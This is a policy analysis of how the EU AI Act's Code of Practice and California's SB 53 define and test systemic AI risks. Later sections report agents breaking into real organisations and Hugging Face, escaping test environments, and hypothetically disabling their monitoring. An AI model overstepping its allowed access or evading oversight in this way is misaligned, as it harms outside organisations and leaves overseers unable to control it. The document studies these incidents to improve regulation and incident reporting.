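California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The damage must be to property, and the harm must come from a single incident, according to a legislative analysis reproduced in California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

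The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains that the law's scope is narrower still, covering models that help to create CBRN weapons, conduct cyber-attacks, do things that would be crimes if a human did them, or evade the control of their developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists these behaviours as alternatives to the thresholds for deaths or damage. On that reading, a model could pose a catastrophic risk by evading control even if nobody was likely to be hurt. The narrower reading, which requires both, is more convincing because the definition starts with the deaths or damage and then links them to an incident.

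All of the Code's four specified risks except harmful manipulation have a counterpart in this list, though the match for cyber offence is only partial. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, a cyberattack counts only if it happens without meaningful human intervention, so an attack in which a gang directs a model step by step might not count. The Code's entry on cyber offence is mainly about attackers of this kind.

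With fixed numerical thresholds, companies can't disagree about whether 60 deaths are enough, as they can about what counts as a "significant impact" under the AI Act. But the thresholds cover only severity, and each company still has to decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material".

Thresholds also produce odd results. An attack that kills 60 people meets California's threshold, but ten unrelated attacks that kill 40 people each do not, even though they kill 400 in total. A recruitment model that unfairly rejects a million people would probably not qualify, because nobody dies and lost wages are not damage to property. The AI Act at least allows a provider to treat such a case as a systemic risk.

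California also leaves the assessment to the companies. Its law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

### Risk from interaction

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act's definition contradicts decades of research on systemic risk. In finance, researchers mostly study how trouble spreads between institutions, while the Act starts from what one advanced model can do. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic.

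The harm has to be large in scale and scope, affecting much of a system and not just a few people. It may be collective, meaning it is worse than the sum of the individual harms. For example, if people can no longer tell which documents are genuine, courts work less well even in cases where nobody has forged anything. The harm may also be irreversible. The last criterion is complexity, which means that connections between the parts of a system let failures spread in ways that are hard to predict.

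These criteria resemble several of the Code's contributing characteristics, such as harm that sets off other risks or is hard to reverse. But the Code considers those characteristics in addition to the link with advanced capabilities, while Hacker and colleagues would drop both that link and the condition of an impact on the Union market. They don't say how many of their criteria a risk must meet or how large the harm must be, so a regulator would still have much of the same discretion.

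They also describe four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- **Single model.** Many organisations depend on one model, and its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- **Several models.** Different models fail in the same way or set each other off, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Trading models at several banks might all sell in a falling market.
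- **Model and platform.** A platform spreads a model's output to a huge audience, as X did with Grok's sexualised images.
- **Model and institution.** A public body or company builds a model into its decisions. If a police force uses past arrests to predict crime, it may keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods and record more arrests there.

Their own list includes failures of a single model, so the comparison with finance doesn't show that the AI Act is wrong to regulate individual models. Under EU financial law, individual institutions can also be "systemically important". The comparison counts more against how the Act selects models, because a model's capabilities are a poor guide to how many organisations depend on it or whether they have an alternative.

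### Discrimination, false information and energy use

Hacker and colleagues test the laws on three examples. For the AI Act, they favour a reading in which a risk counts as specific to the most advanced models if it is significantly higher in them than in other models.

| Risk | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered explicitly | Covered, in their view | Systemic |
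| Hallucinations | Covered if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful | Generally systemic |
| Environmental damage | Probably covered through health and rights | Covered, in their view | Systemic |

They concede that the evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce openly biased answers in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, which increases the total harm. They also argue that discrimination affects the market, even in a narrow economic sense, because biased tools stop employers from finding the best candidates and restrict some groups' access to credit.

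The point about wide use is weaker than the evidence on implicit bias because it concerns reach, and Article 3(65) also requires a link to capabilities. If wide use established that link on the grounds that models become popular because they are capable, almost any harm from a popular model would count as specific to advanced capabilities.

Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are the hardest case for the AI Act because better models generally make fewer of them. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both now long outdated. The harm could still grow if people believe the better model more often. Suppose each model gives 100 answers at these rates, and users act on 10 percent of GPT-3.5's false answers and 20 percent of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 would then mislead them 4 times and GPT-4 about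 6 times. Hacker and colleagues call this "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk, since it depends on how people react in each setting.

On the environment, they argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, especially "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. This shows that these models do more harm, but not that their capabilities cause it. If a developer ran the same model with half the electricity, its energy-related harm would fall by half and its capabilities would stay the same. Energy use therefore fits poorly in a definition based on capabilities.

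### What the Code does about interaction

The criticism applies less to the Code than to Article 3(65). The Code's list of risk sources includes collusion between AI systems and interaction with other systems, so a signatory that considers only how its model behaves in isolation has overlooked part of the list.

However, each signatory assesses its own model. A signatory can run 1,000 copies of its model to watch how they behave together, and can let the model negotiate with a rival's publicly available one. But it usually can't find out which models banks, hospitals and employers have chosen, or see the unpublished results of its competitors' tests.

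Platform providers have the same difficulty, since the DSA requires each risk assessment to be "specific to their services". But the DSA also requires a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the large platforms and search engines. The Board published the first one on 18 November 2025, as UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) notes. If a significant risk concerns several platforms, the Commission can also invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct with specific commitments. The yearly report can show that many services have the same problem, though it doesn't necessarily measure how recurring risks combine.

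The Code requires no comparable joint assessment of models. The AI Office could make one, because it receives the signatories' reports and can obtain access to models. But it would need a method, and Palumbo points out that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. A central bank can add up the losses that one bank's failure would cause at other banks, but it is less clear what an AI regulator would add up to measure a loss of trust in the news.

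### Four models with the same bias

Some combined effects are easier to measure. Suppose four models from different providers screen applications for most of a country's employers. In that country, 100,000 qualified people who write in a certain dialect each apply for four jobs, and a different model screens each application. Each model unfairly rejects 10 percent of these people.

If the models' mistakes are unrelated, very few people are rejected four times:

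100,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

If the models share the same bias and all reject the same people, 10,000 people are each rejected four times. Both cases produce 40,000 unfair rejections, but in the first, most of the people affected still have a fair chance with the other employers, while in the second, 10,000 people have no fair chance anywhere. Real models would probably fall in between.

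Each provider finds the same 10 percent in its own tests, whichever case is true. To tell the cases apart, someone has to give the same applications to all four models and check whether they reject the same people. A provider might do this with its rivals' public models, but it wouldn't know which employers use those models or what instructions the employers give them.

The specificity condition makes this problem worse. A provider that compares its model with others will find them just as biased, and may conclude that the risk isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities. The more widely models share a bias, the easier it is for each provider to leave it off its list, even though applicants then have the fewest alternatives.

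The Code lets a provider consider the combined effect. Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level", and a provider could write a scenario in which most employers use similarly biased models. But it is required to write one only if it has already decided that the risk is systemic.

### Do the rules on deployment fill the gap?

One reply is that hiring is a matter for the companies that build and use recruitment tools. Kierans and colleagues point out that the systemic-risk rules concern capabilities that could cause widespread harm before anyone has chosen a use. Equality law also applies to employers whatever software they use.

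This reply is fairly strong, because a combined effect shrinks when each of its parts does. If the makers of the four tools each reduced unfair rejections from 10 percent to 1 percent, at most 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants would be unfairly rejected by all four, instead of up to 10,000. Nobody would have to measure how the models interact to achieve this.

But each employer sees only its own applicants, so an error rate of 1 percent might look tolerable. If the mistakes were unrelated, the rate would be tolerable in at least one respect, because practically nobody would be rejected four times, but a shared bias would cause 1,000 people to be rejected that often. The toolmakers have the same blind spot as the model providers. They may also be unable to remove the bias, and switching to another model doesn't help if all the available models have it. In that case, pressure on the model providers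 is more useful than another duty for employers.

The rules on deployment cover hallucinations less fully. Hacker and colleagues note that makers of high-risk systems must manage the risk of false output under Article 9, but many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk. A chatbot that gives millions of people wrong information about their pensions might therefore fall outside those rules.

Recital 118 leaves the risks of models inside very large platforms to the DSA unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the platform examines how the model and the service affect each other. For Microsoft's search engine Bing, that would mean testing both the accuracy of the model's answers and what happens when people read those answers instead of visiting several websites. A model that makes few errors could still give millions of people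 the same wrong answer, and they would have less reason to look at a source that might correct it.

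## How have providers and the AI Office applied the categories?

OpenAI's public framework lists only the four systemic risks that the Code makes compulsory, although the Code also requires signatories to search for others. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI searched and found no others, left some out of the public version, or didn't search very hard.

### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI wrote its framework for both the Code and California's SB 53, and uses the same definition for each. The definition covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including deaths and property damage above thresholds close to those in SB 53.

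A shared definition saves a company from running two separate assessments, but the two laws don't cover the same risks. Suppose a team at OpenAI wonders whether a new model treats job applicants unfairly if they write in a certain dialect. Under the Code, the team would consider fundamental rights and then check whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Under OpenAI's definition, it would ask whether the harm is severe, and the definition's only examples are deaths and damage. The word "including" means the definition could still cover discrimination, but OpenAI's section on identifying risks doesn't mention fundamental rights. According to that section, OpenAI takes feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments where appropriate. The list omits the people affected by the models, whom the Code suggests interviewing.

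OpenAI also describes harmful manipulation more narrowly than the Code does. Its description refers to distorted behaviour but not distorted beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. It doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so it is less clear than the Code about whether a model that talks a minister into a bad decision would count.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the perspective of an imaginary AI company, shows what full coverage would look like. The company reviews all five types of risk, always selects the four specified risks, and adds others if they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a large impact on society. It sets tiers and safeguards for every selected risk, including those it added. It also forecasts when its models will pass the highest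 tier they have reached so far. For example, it might estimate a 10 percent chance of passing that tier for cyber risk by March, 50 percent by September and 90 percent by the following summer.

| Risk | OpenAI's public framework | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | One tier |
| CBRN | Three tiers, for chemical and biological threats | One tier, for chemical and biological weapons |
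| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Two tiers, for automated AI research and for sabotage |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Tier left blank, with suggested safeguards |
| Other systemic risks | None named | None named, but a procedure for adding them |

Like OpenAI's framework, the template says little about radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting, because much of the relevant information is classified and the materials are hard to get. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because a model can't help anyone overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. These are good reasons to rate the risk as low, but the Code's entry includes radiological and nuclear weapons alongside chemical and biological ones,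 and a provider is supposed to assess the risk before rating it low. OpenAI does promise further research with national security experts.

METR's August 2025 template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank. The safeguards it lists include publishing the model's standing instructions and not training the model to secretly influence users' opinions. Google DeepMind already has a threshold for manipulation, so the template could have specified a tier, even if nobody yet knows the right level.

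METR warns that its template may not fully comply with the Code. In a November 2025 revision, METR adds that it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied it would have the right headings but would still have to work out most of the content.

OpenAI says less about the categories in its shorter public statements. When it announced its framework in May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the four risks with the phrase "areas including". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, doesn't list the four risks or explain how the company handles loss of control or manipulation. It refers readers to the company's two frameworks and discusses only cybersecurity in any detail, describing a programme that gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's more advanced cyber models.

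### What only the AI Office can see

A signatory's framework describes its general approach, but it searches for other systemic risks separately for each model and sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, expected companies to prepare the first Model Reports in spring 2026. These would cover how the company evaluated the model, under what conditions testers attacked it, and how the company assessed systemic risks.

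The public sees a summary of this report at most, so it might not know whether a provider treated discrimination as a systemic risk in one of its models or dismissed it in two careless sentences. Under METR's template, the company explains in its public model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. This would show how the provider handled discrimination without revealing anything useful to an attacker, because an explanation for excluding discrimination wouldn't include instructions for building a weapon.

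Published documents are better evidence of what a company has promised than of what it has done. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared industry practice with the Code's safety and security measures in July 2025, before the Act's duties applied.

### Do the usual tests match the Code?

A category is of little use to a provider that cannot test for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether well-known benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code.

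The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies use. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. More than half come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30 percent come from BBQ, a test for social bias. The researchers left out benchmarks for programming and mathematics because they considered them less relevant to safety.

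The researchers used an AI model to sort the questions because there were too many to read by hand. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then gave the same sample to three models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most often. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

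Most of the questions concern a few propensities. Gemini linked 104,640 questions to the tendency to make things up, 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. One question can belong to several categories. Only 31 questions concern offensive cyber skills, and 17, or about one in 11,500, concern CBRN capabilities. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, and none covers collusion or conflict between AI systems.

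Prandi and colleagues also added up the questions relevant to each of the four specified risks. The Code doesn't state which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they decided this themselves.

| Specified risk | Questions the study counts as relevant | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
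| CBRN | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading human oversight |

The first figure for manipulation corresponds to 88.2 percent of all the questions, and the study concludes that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. This figure is a very misleading measure of manipulation because it includes every question about made-up answers or bias, and counts questions with both labels twice. Many are ordinary exam questions for which the study treats a wrong answer as a made-up one, but getting the date of a battle wrong isn't manipulation. If only the 642 direct questions count, coverage falls to 0.3 percent, and manipulation is about as neglected as the other three.

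The zeros, too, apply only to these six benchmarks. Specialised tests for the missing capabilities already existed when the study appeared. METR's template lists several, including RepliBench for self-replication, RE-Bench and PaperBench for AI research, and a test of whether models can devise ways around the controls on them. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies run other, often confidential evaluations. They wanted to examine what companies commonly present in public, and their result is convincing on that narrower point.

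The study also used a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, whereas the final Code has 14 and 10. The missing capability is the one that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, so the study can't show how well benchmarks cover it.

More recent evidence comes from the biology trial, AISI's simulated networks and the persuasion experiments, none of which use question sets. These studies are closer to the harms that the Code describes, but they are slow and expensive, and their results aren't sorted by the Code's categories. METR warns that scores don't translate clearly into an ability to cause harm in the real world, which applies to the specialised benchmarks too.

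The drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, but it has far more public test questions than any of the four compulsory risks. However, 96.4 percent of those questions come from one benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. A provider that used only BBQ could miss bias that depends on a combination of characteristics, such as bias specifically against older women. Still, a provider that leaves discrimination off its list can hardly argue that there was no way to measure it.

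### What the AI Office has asked about

After the AI Office's first formal requests for information in August 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

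Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

The reported questions mainly concern loss of control and cyber offence, and none concerns weapons, manipulation or fundamental rights. A regulator can reasonably start with recent failures, and a company that has recently lost track of its agents should have to explain itself. But a list of risks is meant to draw attention to dangers that haven't yet caused a scandal. If the Office only followed the news, OpenAI could go on without tiers for manipulation until manipulation harmed an election.

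Other work at the AI Office is broader. On 16 November it presented an overview of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. The overview covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which the drafters had moved into the loss of control category. Members of the Forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. Harm to individual users from AI companions would fall outside the four specified risks. One of the Forum's new co-chairs is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which led much of the criticism when the drafters removed discrimination from the specified risks.

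Some critics want the Office to be tougher. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of a model from the market. Help Net Security reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

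Checking matters most for risks that a provider leaves out, because the public has few ways to challenge an omission. The Commission's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel, and people who work with a provider can report anonymously as whistleblowers. A job applicant who suspects a model is biased can't use any of these channels to challenge the provider's risk assessment, unless she works in the industry.

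The European Commission study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assigning these responsibilities could help with neglected categories. For example, if a named person owned the risk of manipulation, the AI Office would know whom to ask why that risk has no tiers.

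### When rivals' models are just as dangerous

The Signatory Taskforce, in which companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office, held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. One subject was marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider relax its safeguards or release a riskier model if competitors already offer models that pose the same risk. In its report on the meeting, published on 3 August, the Office took the position that the existence of such a competing model isn't enough, and that providers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure.

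This affects Google DeepMind, whose framework makes such a comparison for misuse risks. Google can keep that passage but would need good evidence each time it relied on it. The company would plausibly have to show that the same attackers can access the other model, that the other model is as good at the particular harmful task, and that its safeguards are weaker.

The argument behind these clauses is also stronger for some categories than for others. Suppose ten criminal gangs want to attack hospitals and can already use a rival provider's unprotected model. A second unprotected model may not increase the number of gangs, so the added risk could be small unless that model is cheaper or easier to use.

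Loss of control is different because the danger comes from the model itself. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 2 percent. The second model nearly doubles the risk, even if a rival was reckless to release the first. A marginal-risk clause therefore should not apply to the assessment of loss of control, and the Office should state separately for each specified risk whether such a clause applies.

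The taskforce also discussed Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. The Office explained that providers can analyse how people use a model and include the results in their assessment of systemic risk. This partly supports OpenAI's preference for dealing with influence operations through monitoring. But the Office presented usage data as an addition to testing before release, so providers still have to test for manipulation first.

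Monitoring could make the largest difference for risks outside the four that the Code specifies. A test before release may show that a model rejects slightly too many applicants from one group, but only usage data can show that employers run ten million applications a year through it. However, a provider that never listed discrimination as a risk has little reason to look for this in its data.

### Which incidents have to be reported?

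Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, a signatory has between 2 and 15 days to make its first report, depending on the harm. The Code also sets deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't list, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters to another computer.

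The four specified risks are defined mostly by what a model enables or by whether people can control it, so one of these risks can become real without a serious incident.

| Event | Which specified risk? | Does the provider have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent, and the police arrest him before he makes any | CBRN | No, because nobody has come to harm |
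| An agent breaks into a company's servers during a test, and the company repairs them within a day | Loss of control, perhaps cyber offence | Probably, if the provider has signed the Code. Less clear under the Act alone |
| An agent switches off its monitoring for a week and does nothing else | Loss of control | Probably not |
| Covert chatbots change the political views of many voters | Harmful manipulation | Doubtful, because a changed opinion isn't in itself one of the listed harms |

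OpenAI informed the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

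The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against a duty to report the attack. Nobody died, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The case for a duty is stronger if the private data the agents obtained included personal data, since data protection law protects a fundamental right. It is also stronger because a model already on the market took part. If only OpenAI's internal research model had been involved, the company could have argued that the duties for models on the EU market didn't apply.

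Those circumstances were partly luck, which supports the warning about future cases. The warning signs that OpenAI missed in late May illustrate it even better. As far as anyone knows, the agents had not yet hurt anybody, so there was probably no serious incident to report. But a report then would have been more useful to the AI Office than one after the break-in, because there was still time to prevent it.

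Companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events, and governments are demanding change, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI's framework describes an internal response plan that defines safety incidents broadly. The company collects and investigates these incidents before working out which ones it has to report. It may therefore already have information about near misses that it has no duty to pass on at the time.

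The AI Office can also learn about near misses more slowly, because the Code requires signatories to take them into account in later risk assessments. METR's revised template includes a full reassessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, but that is a very long time when agents have just found a way onto the internet. The Office can also demand information, as it did in 2026, but it has to suspect something before it knows what to ask.

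Requiring companies to report every near miss would produce too many reports. If a company runs a million agent tasks a week and agents try to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000, it would have to file 100 reports a week, most of them trivial. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or disables its monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would fit the definition of loss of control much better than a count of injuries does. Christoph sees incident reports as a way to find out where earlier evaluations fell short, and an escape shows this just as well when no one is hurt.

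Harm that builds up gradually is harder to capture with rules about single events. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on a separate duty, which covers incidents with high-risk systems, for assuming that one system causes one incident. Their example is German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without anyone agreeing to raise them. They want the guidelines to recognise that harm can come from interactions between systems and from many small occurrences. The rules for general-purpose models have the same weakness, because each provider reports on its own model. If several models together pushed up prices or shut the same applicants out of work, every provider might truthfully say that it knew of no serious incident.
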